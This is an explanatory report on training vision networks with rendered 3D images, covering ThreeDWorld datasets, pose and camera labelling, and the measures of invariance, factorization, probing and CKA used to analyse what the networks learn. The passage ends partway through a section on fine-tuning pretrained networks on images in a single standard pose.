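# Training vision models on rendered 3D images: how variation in pose, distance, lighting and background shapes what they learn

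## How a game engine produces labelled training images

A rendered image is one that a computer program calculates from a three-dimensional description of a scene that specifies the shapes, their surfaces, the lights and the camera's position. The technique comes from film and video games. Researchers also use rendered images to train computer vision systems, which report what a picture shows, and some neuroscientists use them to study which kinds of training make an artificial network's activity resemble that of a primate's visual system. Both groups value rendering because it lets them choose where an object stands, which way it faces, how far away it is and what lies behind it. They can change one of these, keep the others fixed, and train a new network to see what difference the change made.

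Photographs come with no record of any of this, so a person has to label each one afterwards, for example with the word "chair". People have done this for ImageNet, whose best-known part holds roughly 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, but one word per photograph is a relatively easy kind of label to produce. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimates that checking 60,000 photographs for 200 classes of object would naively take 80 times the effort of naming one object in each of 150,000. Labelling pose, the direction in which an object faces, takes still more work. An annotator usually picks a 3D model that resembles the photographed object and turns it until it lines up with the picture. For *ImageNet3D* (2024), 30 annotators marked the position and viewpoint of more than 86,000 objects. The fit can look right on the flat image and still be wrong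 in depth. *Every9D-22M* (2026) describes this weakness and also greatly reduces the manual work, producing 22.8 million labelled images from about 1,000 manual annotations.

Photographs are hard to adjust, even if labelling them becomes cheaper. *PUG* (2023), which introduced a family of rendered image sets, gives viewpoint and time of day as examples of things that are hard to change. Researchers can only sort photographs by such factors. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) provides 7,983 photographs labelled for context, pose, shape, texture and weather, and tests the effect of pose by putting some poses in the training set and others in the test set. But two photographs of a bus from different sides usually show different buses on different streets, so if a network recognises one and misses the other, researchers can't be sure that pose was the cause. When the same 3D elephant is rendered first on a road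 and then in a museum, with nothing else changed, any difference in the network's output comes from the background.

### The networks and how researchers test them

Most of the experiments train convolutional neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a series of layers. In each layer, a set of small filters, typically grids of 3 by 3 numbers, slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath, sums the products and, in the usual design, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result, called an activation, is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer works on those activations, so early filters pick up edges and patches of colour, while deep ones respond to larger arrangements, such as a wheel. The last layer turns the activations into an answer, such as a score for each category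 or the distance to the object.

Training means finding good values for the weights, the numbers in the network's filters, which start out random. The network produces answers for a batch of images, a formula called the loss measures how far the answers are from the labels, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The program goes through the whole image set many times, and each full pass is an epoch. Only the variables that appear in the loss affect the weight updates directly. The scene variables are all the quantities that the renderer sets for an image. Those the network must predict are its target variables, and the others that change from image to image are non-target variables.

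Most networks are pretrained on a broad task with a large image set, then fine-tuned on a smaller set for their final task, so that the weights start from something useful. In *ThreeDWorld*, for example, Gan, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) pretrained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, for 100 epochs on rendered images. They then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on photographs of subjects such as aircraft, birds and food, starting at a tenth of the original learning rate (which sets how much the weights change at each step). The network's score on the photographs measures how useful the pretraining on rendered images was.

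To fit a linear probe, the researcher freezes the network's weights, feeds it a set of images and records one layer's activations for each image as a list of numbers, *h*. The researcher then fits the formula *y* = *w*·*h* + *b*, which predicts a scene variable *y*, such as distance, as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For categories, the researcher fits one formula per category and picks the category with the highest score. If the predictions are accurate on images that were not used in the fit, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probes are useful for studying what networks learn from variation in their training images because they can detect even variables the network was never trained to report.

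### One image, from mesh to pixels

A rendered object begins as a mesh, a surface of small flat faces that meet at their corners. *Ultimate3D* (He, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents an object by its vertices (the corner points, each with three coordinates), the faces that join them, and its appearance data. The appearance data covers materials, which determine how a surface reflects light (how glossy or rough it is), and textures, which are flat pictures, such as wood grain, that the renderer wraps around the mesh. Each object also has its own coordinate frame, with a centre, an upright axis and a front direction.

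The scene supplies the lights and the surroundings, a room or a stretch of landscape with its own meshes. Placing the object in the scene takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, and so does placing the camera. The object's pose relative to the camera determines where the object appears in the image and from which side, and the program can calculate this pose exactly. If *T*<sub>O</sub> transforms points from the object's frame into the world frame, and *T*<sub>C</sub> does the same for the camera, then the relative pose is *T*<sub>C</sub>⁻¹*T*<sub>O</sub>, which also has six degrees of freedom. He et al. keep their objects upright, aim the camera at the object's centre and never tilt it sideways, which leaves three: the angle φ around the object, the angle θ above or below it, and the distance *D*, measured in multiples of the object's largest extent.

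The camera then projects the scene onto a flat image. A point *X* to the side, *Y* up and *Z* ahead of the camera appears at *u* = *fX*/*Z* and *v* = *fY*/*Z*, where *f* is the focal length. Dividing by *Z* makes distant objects look smaller. A game engine projects every face of every mesh this way, works out which pixels each face covers, keeps the nearest surface at each pixel, and colours the pixel according to the material, the lights and the angle of the surface. This method, called rasterisation, is fast. However, game engines "prioritize frame rate over image quality" (*NViSII*, 2021), and their treatment of materials and light falls short of ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene.

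The numbers a game engine uses to render an image also serve as the image's labels. A sample script by Gan and colleagues puts a small table at the point (0, 0, 0) with no rotation and a camera at (1, 2.5, 2). The distance from the camera to that point is √(1² + 2.5² + 2²), or about 3.35 metres, and the camera sits about 48 degrees above the horizontal. Both values follow from the coordinates in the script, so nobody has to measure them. The renderer can also label every pixel with the distance to the surface there, the object that surface belongs to, and the direction it faces.

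The other labels are exact, but a person still has to choose the category, for example by deciding that a given mesh is a chair. They do this once per 3D model, and the label then applies to thousands of images rendered from it.

### ThreeDWorld

Gan and colleagues at MIT, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Stanford and Harvard built ThreeDWorld (TDW), the platform behind most of the image sets relevant to this report. They released it in July 2020 and presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Besides rendering images, TDW simulates the physics of collisions, cloth and fluids and the sounds of impacts. Its two lead developers, Schwartz and Alter, explained in *ThreeDWorld (TDW) Tutorial* (2022) that the team built it because labelled data is laborious and expensive to collect, and because people can hardly label some quantities at all, such as an object's mass.

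The platform has two parts, the build and the controller. The build is a compiled program that runs on Unity, a widely used game engine, and handles rendering and physics. The controller is a Python script that the researcher writes. It sends the build a list of commands over a network connection. The build carries them out, advances the simulation by one step and returns any data the script requested. Each of the more than 200 commands does one small thing, such as loading a scene, adding an object with a given position, rotation and scale, moving the camera, pointing it at an object or returning an image. To produce a million images, a researcher writes a loop that uses a handful of these commands. The loop sets values such as each object's position and rotation, so it can also save them to a file next to each image as labels.

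The 3D models come from a library, in which Gan and colleagues counted around 2,500 models in 200 categories, including furniture, appliances, animals, vehicles and toys. Schwartz and Alter put the number at over 2,800 by April 2022. The developers scaled the models to their real-world size and gave each a canonical orientation. Without that orientation, rotation labels would be useless, since the same quarter turn might show one chair from the side and another from the back. For lighting, the platform has over 100 panoramic photographs, half taken indoors and half outdoors, which serve as skyboxes. TDW wraps one around the scene to supply the distant background and much of the light.

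TDW has moved to long-term support and will get only minor updates and bug fixes, according to *ThreeDWorld (TDW)*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Instead of using a platform like TDW, *PUG* worked directly in Unreal Engine, a rival of Unity with a reputation for realism. It criticised TDW's simulator for being closed source, which limits what outsiders can contribute.

### Two sets of 1.3 million images

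Gan and colleagues used TDW to make a set of 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet. For each image, the controller places one of 2,000 models at random in an environment with random weather and time of day, puts the camera at a random position and points it at the object. This is easy to program, but a wall or tree often blocks the camera's view of the object, and rendering every image at full quality only to discard many of them would waste time.

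The controller runs each model through two loops. The first searches for usable positions. It shrinks the window to 32 by 32 pixels, sets the quality to the minimum and renders a segmentation image, in which flat colours mark the objects. The program reduces this image to a single pixel, whose grey value indicates how much of the frame the object fills. It takes this reading twice for every candidate view, once with the camera and object high above the scene, where nothing can block the view, and once with them in their places among the scenery, in the same positions relative to each other. Comparing the two readings shows how much of the object the scenery hides. If the view passes, the controller stores the positions and rotations, and the second loop uses them to render the final image at 256 by 256 pixels and high quality.

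Gan and colleagues write that a view passes when the difference between the two grey values exceeds 0.55. Read literally, this would keep the views in which scenery hides the object and reject the clear ones. The number is more likely a ratio, so that a view passes when the grey value with the scenery in place is more than 55 percent of the unobstructed one. Either way, the test is clearly meant to reject views in which the object is hidden. As a result, the set contains few heavily hidden objects, which are common in photographs of ordinary rooms and streets.

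Several years later, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) at MIT used the same platform for *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*. "Latents" is their word for scene variables. Gan and colleagues had wanted to know whether rendered images could replace ImageNet, whereas Xie and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained to estimate an object's position and orientation with networks trained to name the object. They presented the work in April 2025 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

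Xie and colleagues' image set, TDW-117, also has 1.3 million images, but it uses only 548 models in 117 categories, so each model appears about 2,400 times on average. For each image, the program starts from one of 10 scenes, chooses a random skybox, and gives the camera a random position and the object a random position and pose. It then turns the camera away from the object by a random amount, so that the object is off-centre in the frame. In the earlier set, the camera always pointed at the object, so the object's position in the frame hardly varied and a network could have learned little about it. With the extra turn, all six numbers that describe the object's pose relative to the camera vary. Xie and colleagues recorded each object's category, identity, distance, place in the frame and rotation, and a network can be trained to predict any of these without rendering new images.

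Xie and colleagues scaled every object in TDW-117 so that its longest axis has the same length, which makes a toy car as long as a lorry. This scaling makes apparent size a usable clue to distance. It is a large departure from photographs and from TDW's default of real-world scale.

They also made a version with 100 million images, and sets in which some of the variables change less. Rendering is fast enough to make this practical. Gan and colleagues measured 168 high-quality images per second, at 256 by 256 pixels, on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. At that speed, one card renders 1.3 million images in a little over two hours and 100 million in about a week, not counting the time needed to search for positions or write to disk. More realistic images take longer. *PUG* reports about one second per image at 512 by 512 pixels on a V100, a data-centre card, so 100 million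 images would take a single card more than three years.

Both TDW sets draw their variables at random, whereas PUG: Animals contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. In a full grid like this, every animal appears equally often with every background, and a researcher can deliberately leave any combination out of the training set. However, each added variable multiplies the number of images, and the grid limits a continuous quantity such as distance to a few values. Random draws cover the whole range of a continuous variable. If the program draws each variable independently, the variables are unrelated on average, though a small batch of images will still contain a few chance pairings.

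### Rendered images and generated images

Since about 2022, "synthetic images" has more often meant pictures that generative neural networks make from text. *Towards Unsupervised Learning of Generative Models for 3D Controllable Image Synthesis* (2019) distinguishes generative networks from classical renderers. A classical renderer needs a complete description of the 3D scene, which gives full control over its content. A generative network makes an image from a latent code, a list of numbers with no assigned meanings, and can learn to do so from images without any 3D description.

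In a rendered image, the experimenter knows the distance is 3.35 metres because they set the positions that determine it. If they instead prompt a generative model for "a chair seen from behind, far away", they have to check the result by eye or with another network that estimates the pose, which brings back the labelling problem of photographs. *PUG* notes that it is not uncommon for generative models to ignore part of the prompt. It is also hard to change one variable at a time, because a new prompt may alter the chair and the room along with the viewpoint.

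Hybrid methods help to quantify the difference. To teach multimodal language models to recognise viewpoints, He and colleagues render a 3D object in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, then pass its outline and depth map to SDXL, an image generator from 2023, which paints a realistic picture over that geometry. They showed people 225 randomly chosen pairs of images, each a plain rendering beside the generated picture, with three people judging each pair. The generated picture preserved the object's 3D structure in 93 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for an earlier method that passed on outlines without depth. The generated images are far more varied and lifelike than the plain renderings, and a few wrong labels may not matter much for fine-tuning a large model. But the recorded pose may not match the picture in about 7 percent of cases, and each image takes several seconds to generate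 on an H100, a far more powerful card than the one that rendered 168 images a second. A newer generator might reduce the errors, but the label would still record the pose requested, which the network may not have reproduced.

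## Invariance, encoding and how each is measured

A network that names objects has to give the same answer for a cup whichever way the cup faces. It can do this if its activations contain no information about the angle, or if they encode the angle precisely but the angle doesn't change which name the last layer produces. Naming accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers need definitions and measurements that apply to the activations themselves.

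*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines nuisances and invariance using mutual information. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) is the number of bits by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A variable *n* that affects the image is a nuisance for the target *y* if *I*(*y*; *n*) = 0. A layer's activations *z* are invariant to *n* if *I*(*z*; *n*) = 0.

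By this definition, whether pose is a nuisance depends on the images as well as the task. People mostly photograph cups upright and from the side, so pose in photographs carries some information about category. In TDW-117 the program draws each object's pose at random, which makes pose a nuisance for naming. A network may still need a nuisance to work out its answer. Xie and colleagues measure rotation from each 3D model's canonical orientation, and they point out that a network must therefore learn something about what an object is before it can estimate how far the object has turned. Category is independent of rotation in their images, which makes it a nuisance for this task, but a network that discarded category in its early layers would do badly.

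Achille and Soatto also prove a limit on how much information a layer's activations *z* can carry about a nuisance *n*. If the layer is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything the image *x* reveals about the target *y*, then *I*(*z*; *n*) ≤ *I*(*z*; *x*) − *I*(*x*; *y*). Identifying one of 117 equally common categories takes log₂ 117 ≈ 6.9 bits. If the activations carried 8 bits about the image, at most 1.1 bits would be left for the angle, roughly enough to tell front from back. A network can therefore become invariant by keeping less information, and Achille and Soatto argue that narrow layers and noise during training encourage this. But an ordinary layer has thousands of continuous activations, which differ for almost every image, so strict invariance is rare. Most measurements instead estimate how strongly a variable affects the activations, or how easily a simple formula can extract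 it from them.

### Four ways to handle the angle of a cup

Suppose a network names cups and teapots seen from many angles. If a cup produces the same activations from every side, the network has discarded information about the angle. If the activations shift as the cup turns but stay on the cup side of the classifier's boundary, the network tolerates changes in angle, and a probe could still recover the angle. Factorization is a stricter form of tolerance, in which turning the cup shifts the activations only along directions that don't distinguish cups from teapots. In an entangled code, turning the cup shifts the activations along the direction that separates cups from teapots, so a cup seen from one side may be indistinguishable from a teapot seen from another.

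Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, provide a score for invariance and another for factorization. For the angle of an object, the formulas are:

invariance = 1 − var(angle) / var(all)

factorization = 1 − var(angle, within the other variables' directions) / var(angle)

Here var(angle) is the variance, summed over all activations, when only the angle changes, and var(all) is the variance across the whole image set. To find the other variables' directions, Lindsey and Issa average the activations over all angles for each scene. They then run principal component analysis on the averages to find the directions of greatest variance, and keep enough of them to account for 90 percent of the variance.

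A layer with two activations is enough to show how the scores behave. The table gives made-up activations for a cup and a teapot, each seen from the front and from the side. The classifier outputs "cup" when the first activation is above zero.

| Code | Cup, front | Cup, side | Teapot, front | Teapot, side | Invariance | Factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) | 1 | undefined |
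| Factorized | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | (−5, 5) | (−5, −5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tolerated | (8, 4) | (2, −4) | (−2, 4) | (−8, −4) | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Entangled | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−10, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

In the tolerated code, the cup's average is (5, 0), and turning the cup moves the activations by (3, 4) to either side of that average. The angle therefore contributes a variance of 3² + 4² = 25. The difference between cup and teapot contributes another 5² = 25, so invariance is 1 − 25/50 = 0.5. The two objects' averages differ only in the first activation, so only 3² = 9 of the angle's variance overlaps with the difference between objects, and factorization is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64.

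The classifier labels all four images correctly with the erased, factorized and tolerated codes, although the angle causes half of the variance in the last two. Good classification therefore does not imply invariance. With the entangled code, the cup from the side and the teapot from the front have identical activations, so no classifier can label more than three of the four images correctly. The invariance score is still 0.5, the same as for the factorized code.

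Factorization matters even when every answer is right, because a code that isn't factorized can be more easily disrupted by noise. In the tolerated code, the side view of the cup lies only 2 units from the boundary, compared with 5 in the factorized code, so a smaller disturbance can cause a mistake. Lindsey and Issa simulated this with ten two-valued variables, tilting the directions of two of them towards each other and adding noise. Classifiers trained on a few examples did worse as the tilt increased. Lindsey and Issa also report that networks with more factorized codes better predict recordings from primate brains.

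A code can score high for invariance and still encode the variable. If turning an object moved the second activation by only 1 instead of 5, the factorized code would score 1 − 1/26 = 0.96 for invariance, yet the sign of that activation would still reveal the angle without error. By Achille and Soatto's definition, this code is not invariant at all. The invariance score also depends on how widely the experimenter changes each variable. Lindsey and Issa made 4,000 test images from 100 scenes, with ten versions of each scene for each of four variables, and turned objects by up to 90 degrees either way. A narrower range would have made the same networks look more invariant to pose. They changed the lighting by adjusting the brightness, contrast and colours of finished images, and the camera view by cropping them. Neither change moves a shadow or reveals a new side of an object, as a renderer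 could.

High factorization scores can also come cheaply, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Lindsey and Issa therefore compare trained networks with an untrained ResNet-50. The 90 percent cut-off is arbitrary too, so they provide a second version without one:

factorization = 1 − tr(*C*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub>) / √(tr(*C*<sub>1</sub>²) tr(*C*<sub>2</sub>²))

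*C*<sub>1</sub> is the covariance matrix of the activations when only the angle changes, *C*<sub>2</sub> is the covariance matrix when everything else changes, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the codes in the table, this version gives the same values as the first. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds another check: if the factors occupy separate directions, the numbers of dimensions they take up individually should add up to the number they take up together.

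### Equivariance

Activations are equivariant to a variable if they change in a predictable way when it changes. For an object's angle, this means that the same rule converts the activations at one angle into those at another for every object. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations and *g* for a turn of the object, then *f*(*g*·*x*) = *ρ*(*g*)*f*(*x*), where *ρ*(*g*) is the rule. Invariance is the special case in which the rule changes nothing, so *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*).

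Some tasks need equivariance. In the mental rotation test from cognitive psychology, a person sees two pictures of an unfamiliar 3D shape and decides whether the second shows the same shape rotated or its mirror image. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) applies this test to vision networks and argues that a network needs to preserve enough pose information to tell a rotated shape from its reflection.

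Equivariance does not guarantee that the angle is encoded separately from identity. The entangled code is equivariant, because turning either object from front to side subtracts (10, 0). Equivariance also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the angle. Suppose the cup's activations are (5, 5) from the front and (5, −5) from the side, while the teapot's are (−5, −5) and (−5, 5). Turning either object flips the sign of the second activation, so the code is equivariant, and its factorization score is 1. But a positive second activation means "front" for the cup and "side" for the teapot, so no single weighted sum gives the angle of both.

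One way to measure equivariance is to fit a linear map from the activations for the original images to those for the transformed ones and test how well it predicts them. Features that the map leaves nearly unchanged count as invariant. *SEIS* (2026) criticises this method for treating invariance as a special case of equivariance in individual features, and proposes separate scores for the two at each layer. Other methods try to predict the size of the transformation from the activations, which *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes as a direct measure of how much the activations encode about the transformation.

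### Linear decoding, layer by layer

Linear decoding means fitting the probes described earlier to each layer in turn and plotting how well its activations predict a variable. Xie and colleagues did this for their TDW networks with 2,000 images kept out of training. Many layers have far more activations than there were images, so when a layer had more than 6,515, they multiplied its activations by a random matrix to reduce them to 6,515 numbers. For 2,000 points, this projection very probably preserves all squared distances between them to within about 10 percent. They used a linear classifier for categories and a ridge regression for continuous variables such as position. They fitted each probe on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every image had been in a test set.

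For a continuous variable, the usual score is *R*², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions explain. A low *R*² can be hard to interpret. *seq-JEPA* (2025) predicted an object's rotation from a network's combined summary of several views with an *R*² of 0.141, and concluded that the summary holds little to no information about rotation. That seems fair as a rough description, but a strictly invariant code would score zero.

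Decoding can improve from one layer to the next even though information can't increase. Each layer computes its activations from those before it, so a deep layer can't contain anything about the angle that the pixels lacked, but it can rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. A rise in the curve means the variable has become easier to decode, while a fall may mean that the network has discarded information about it or that the probe can't decode its new form.

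A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this on a vision transformer trained to count the shapes in simple pictures. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each. Huang and Chang ran the network on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed, then copied the activations of the remaining shape's patch from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the count from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count from them with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

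The method of fitting matters too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed a language model, Llama-2-7B, for the birth years of named people. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights, and along each principal direction of the activations it gives the weight

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the covariance with the variable, σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, and *n* is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance covariance. If the spread is a hundred times smaller, the typical chance weight is a hundred times larger.

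The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit it, 0.067 against 0.251 for the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues then swapped the part of the activations along each probe's direction between two people, which should move the predicted decade of birth from one person's to the other's. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With the ridge probe it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by searching directly for a direction that moved the prediction. Xie and colleagues' use of ridge regression for continuous variables guards against the worst of this problem, but only an intervention on the activations could show that their networks use those variables. The size of the effect in vision networks is also unknown.

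### Centered kernel alignment

Decoding concerns one variable at a time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, gives one number for the similarity between two whole layers. Let *X* be a table with a row for each image and a column for each activation in a layer of one network, and let *Y* be the same for another network and the same images. After subtracting each column's mean,

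CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from working out how similar every pair of images is within each network and then comparing the two sets of similarities. The networks can therefore have different numbers of activations. CKA stays the same if someone rotates a network's activation space or multiplies all its activations by one constant, but it does change if they stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues show why it has to. Any measure that ignored every such stretching would give the same score to all layers with at least as many independent activations as there are images.

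CKA between the erased and factorized codes in the table is 0.71. If turning an object moves the second activation by only 1, as in the earlier variation, CKA with the erased code rises to 0.999. That is almost the maximum, even though the erased code contains no information about the angle and the angle can be read perfectly from the other code.

This happens because CKA squares the variance of each direction. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived that if noise replaces one principal component of a set of activations, CKA falls roughly by that component's share of the summed squared variances. The angle in the example has 1/25 of the variance of identity and so 1/625 of the weight. Cloos, Li and colleagues also adjusted random numbers until their CKA with brain recordings from monkeys was close to 1. In one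 dataset, the monkeys attended to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and even then a classifier identified which one less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the recordings. A related measure, the angular Procrustes score, rotates one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and is more sensitive to small components. It gives 0.87 for the pair of codes that scores 0.999 on CKA.

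*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures amount to comparing what linear probes would read from two layers, averaged over a wide range of possible targets, so a difference in one variable can disappear in the average. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead calls two layers similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input. That definition distinguishes the code that erased the angle from the one that kept a faint trace of it, but it ignores how hard the information is to extract.

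CKA can also understate similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which moving the activations for a single image in one of two identical copies of a representation reduced CKA almost to zero, though the classes remained just as easy to separate.

CKA also depends on the number of images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared tables of random numbers and found that the standard CKA formula approaches 1 as activations increasingly outnumber images. For two unrelated random tables with *P* columns and *N* rows, CKA is about *P* / (*P* + *N* + 1). With 200 rows and 8,192 columns that is 0.976, the value *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) measured. A corrected version of CKA that subtracts this bias reduced it to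 0.001.

Xie and colleagues compared their networks using 2,000 images. With that many images, two unrelated random tables with 25,000 columns each, about the size of a late convolutional layer in ResNet-18, would have a CKA of 0.93. Unrelated layers would score lower than that by chance, because real activations are strongly correlated with one another. Xie and colleagues do not mention correcting for this bias, so their CKA values may be too high. Their comparisons between networks at the same layer are more reliable, because those networks share one architecture and were tested on the same images.

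## Object pose and camera position

The cup in the previous section turned around one vertical axis. In a rendered scene, an object can turn around three axes and the camera can also move, so a pose label needs a more precise definition.

### Three angles, six outputs

Xie and colleagues describe an object's pose with three Euler angles, successive turns away from its canonical orientation. They measure the turns in the camera's frame, where *x* runs across the image, *y* runs up it and *z* runs into the scene. A turn in the *xy* plane tilts the object within the picture, a turn in the *yz* plane tips its top towards or away from the camera, and a turn in the *zx* plane spins it as if on a turntable. The order of the turns affects the result, so a dataset has to use the same order throughout.

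The angles are measured relative to the camera, not the room, so they can change while the object stands still. If the camera swivels 20 degrees on the spot, the label changes by 20 degrees, but the camera still sees the same sides of the object, which only shifts across the image and stretches slightly. Every image in TDW-117 includes a random swivel of this kind, so a network needs the object's position in the frame as well as its appearance to get the rotation right.

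Raw angles cause trouble where the circle closes. If the true angle is 359 degrees and the network outputs 1, the answer is off by 2 degrees, but a squared-error loss treats it as off by 358. If two nearly identical images have the labels 359 and 1, the output with the lowest average loss is 180, which is the opposite direction. Xie and colleagues avoid this by giving each angle two outputs and training them to match its sine and cosine. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and for two angles *a* and *b* the squared distance between the points is

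(sin *a* − sin *b*)² + (cos *a* − cos *b*)² = 2 − 2 cos(*a* − *b*)

If each angle is represented by its sine and cosine, the squared distance between two such pairs depends only on the difference between the angles. It is about 0.001 for angles 2 degrees apart and reaches its maximum, 4, for opposite directions. Three angles need six outputs because the sine alone is ambiguous: 30 and 150 degrees have the same sine. A network trained on only these six numbers predicts recordings from monkeys' visual areas nearly as well as one trained on 117 categories, as a later section discusses.

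Encoding an angle as its sine and cosine doesn't help with symmetrical objects. A plain bottle looks the same however far it has spun, so the labels for that rotation are effectively random. A model then gets the lowest loss by predicting the average sine and the average cosine, which are both zero and don't correspond to any angle. Wang, Cai and colleagues started with 100 products for OR-Bench, a test of how well models judge rotation, and dropped 27 because symmetry made their orientation ambiguous (*Rotated, but How Far?*, 2026). Euler angles are also ambiguous when the middle rotation reaches 90 degrees, because the other two then spin the object around the same axis and many different pairs of angles describe one pose.

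### Turning the object or moving the camera

Imagine a chair in the middle of a room, facing the camera, with a window to the left and a bookcase behind it. You can get a picture of the chair from the side, facing left, either by giving the chair a quarter turn towards the window or by moving the camera a quarter of the way around the chair to the right.

The chair has the same outline, visible parts and label in both pictures. The label is the same because it depends only on the relative pose *T*<sub>C</sub>⁻¹*T*<sub>O</sub>. The lighting and background differ. After the chair turns, it faces the window, so light falls on its seat and the front of its backrest, and the bookcase is still behind it. After the camera moves, the window is behind the chair, and the side nearest the camera is in shadow.

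If all the training images come from this one room and only the camera moves, every left-facing view of the chair has the window behind it. A network could then learn a shortcut, predicting the angle from the window and ignoring the chair. If only the chair turns, the background carries no information about the angle, but the light always comes from the left of the picture, so the network is never trained on a backlit chair. TDW-117 uses random cameras, poses and skyboxes, so neither the background nor the light reliably predicts the pose.

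Some experiments move only the camera, as happens when someone mounts a robot's camera in a new place. *G3VLA* (2026) re-rendered 500 simulated demonstrations of robot tasks, each from one of 16 camera positions, and used them to train π0, a model that converts camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model succeeded in 86.1 percent of attempts from those 16 positions and 80.6 percent from eight new ones, a drop of 5.5 points. A version with built-in 3D geometry scored 89.1 and 87.0 percent. These results don't include a model trained from a single camera position, so they don't show how much training on 16 positions helped.

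### Covering the grid of categories and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, measured how a training set's coverage of object and viewpoint pairings affects accuracy on the pairings it lacks. They rendered 15,000 realistic street scenes with five car models, and divided the angle around the car, from 0 to 90 degrees, into five bins of 18 degrees. They held out five of the 25 combinations, one for each car and each bin. For example, a network might train on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, then have to name a Thunderbird seen from the side and report its angle.

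They built training sets from the other 20 combinations, with each set covering a different share of the grid. Every set had 3,400 images, so one that covered twice as many combinations had half as many images of each. Wider coverage still raised accuracy substantially on the held-out combinations, while accuracy on the combinations in the training set fell somewhat. They found the same pattern in iLab-2M, a set of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, so it isn't an artefact of rendering.

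The benefit of wider coverage can't be explained entirely by some training angle being closer to the held-out one. Madan and colleagues started with the angles nearest to the held-out combinations and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

They also compared a single network that reported both the car and the viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each task. On combinations from the training set, the single network did as well or slightly better. On held-out combinations the separate networks won by a wide margin, even when they had an eighth as many neurons. Madan and colleagues' explanation is that the tasks pull neurons in opposite directions. A neuron that helps to name the car should respond in the same way from every angle, and a neuron that helps to estimate the angle should respond in the same way to every car. To test this they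 scored each neuron on two properties. Selectivity measures how much more active the neuron is for its preferred category than for the rest, and invariance is

*I* = 1 − (highest activation − lowest activation)

where the activations are the neuron's averages for its preferred category at each viewpoint, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For neurons that respond mainly to viewpoint, the two roles swap. The combined score rose with coverage and was higher in the separate networks, matching the pattern in accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it recurs elsewhere. The researchers behind *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) improved recognition at unseen orientations in three different ways, and each time neurons in the middle layers tended to become more selective for category and more invariant to orientation.

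The main test pairs cars with viewpoints that appear in training only with other cars. Madan and colleagues also tested angles from the side to the back of the car, which no training image showed, and report that wider coverage helped there too.

### When only some objects turn

A training set may show some objects from every side and others from only a few. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who turns toys over by hand but sees heavy furniture in only some poses. If a network could learn what rotation does to any object from the objects shown from every side, it would need less data on the others.

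Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, looked for this kind of carry-over between classes. They rendered 3D models from 54 classes, 50 models per class, against photographic backgrounds, producing about 7 million images with controlled changes in pose, position, size, background and lighting colour. They then took 11 networks pretrained by other researchers, mostly on photographs, and fine-tuned them on images in which every object had one standard pose.

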